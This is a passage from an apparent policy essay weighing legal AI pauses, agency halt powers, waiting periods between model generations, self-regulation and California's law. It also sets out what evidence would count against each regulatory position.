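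The case for a legal requirement is strongest for pausing at a capability threshold, though there is also the least basis for writing a detailed rule about it. A pause is meant to prevent the largest harms, and a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Voluntary promises to pause have already proved fragile. But lawmakers have almost no practice to copy. Anthropic never had to carry out its original promise, and OpenAI's 2026 pause followed an accident rather than a model reaching a threshold. Even the companies often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a law that fixed one now might stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through.

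Lawmakers could instead give an agency the power to order a temporary halt, require it to publish its reasons where secrecy allows, and let a court review the order quickly. The wording of the grounds for a halt would matter. Anthropic's leaked draft required an "imminent" risk, but a model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen might cause no deaths for a year after its release. A court could therefore decide that the danger was foreseeable but not imminent, and the government would lose its chance to act.

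Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this trouble because anyone with access to a company's records can count days, though someone would still have to decide which models are "much stronger". Suppose a developer uses each model to help build the next and takes 120 days per generation, or about three generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to between 180 and 210 days, or about two generations a year. The effect would be smaller if staff could make progress with older models in the meantime. A wait that bound only American companies would also shrink their lead over foreign ones, so the United States would probably want an agreement with China before making it long.

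### What would count against each position

The accord will soon produce evidence on whether companies can police themselves. If several companies miss the December and January dates, or if auditors find serious faults and nothing happens, Cato and the Trump administration would have to accept that a moral obligation was too weak to hold companies to even an undemanding pledge. They could no longer argue that more time would help, because the companies chose the dates. Meeting the dates would give their view some support, but it would show only that companies will form teams and hire auditors, not that they would delay a profitable model because an auditor objected.

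People who see voluntary practice as a trial should expect frameworks to become clearer and stricter as companies gain experience, but some have become vaguer. If that continues, they would have to accept that competition is shaping the practice more than learning is, and that waiting will give lawmakers a worse model to copy. They would also have to set an end date for the trial in advance.

A self-regulatory organisation would lose much of its appeal if its members controlled its budget and appointments, or if it never penalised a large company despite clear breaches. Hassabis and the Council on Foreign Relations would then have to accept direct regulation by a public agency, which would make rules more slowly and probably have less expert staff. If Congress refuses to give the body any legal powers, its supporters should stop calling it equivalent to FINRA.

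People who want legislation now have to accept that it could add paperwork without improving safety. California's law is an early test. If, after a few years, the developers it covers are no better at containing their tests, reporting incidents or following their frameworks than those it doesn't, Wheeler and Amodei would have to accept that the duties were badly designed and should be repealed or replaced. If small developers left the market while the largest grew, they would have to concede that Sacks was right about the law's effect, whatever the motive behind it. A pause that mainly moved frontier development to countries with weaker rules would count against national limits on training, but not against requiring frameworks or evaluations at home.
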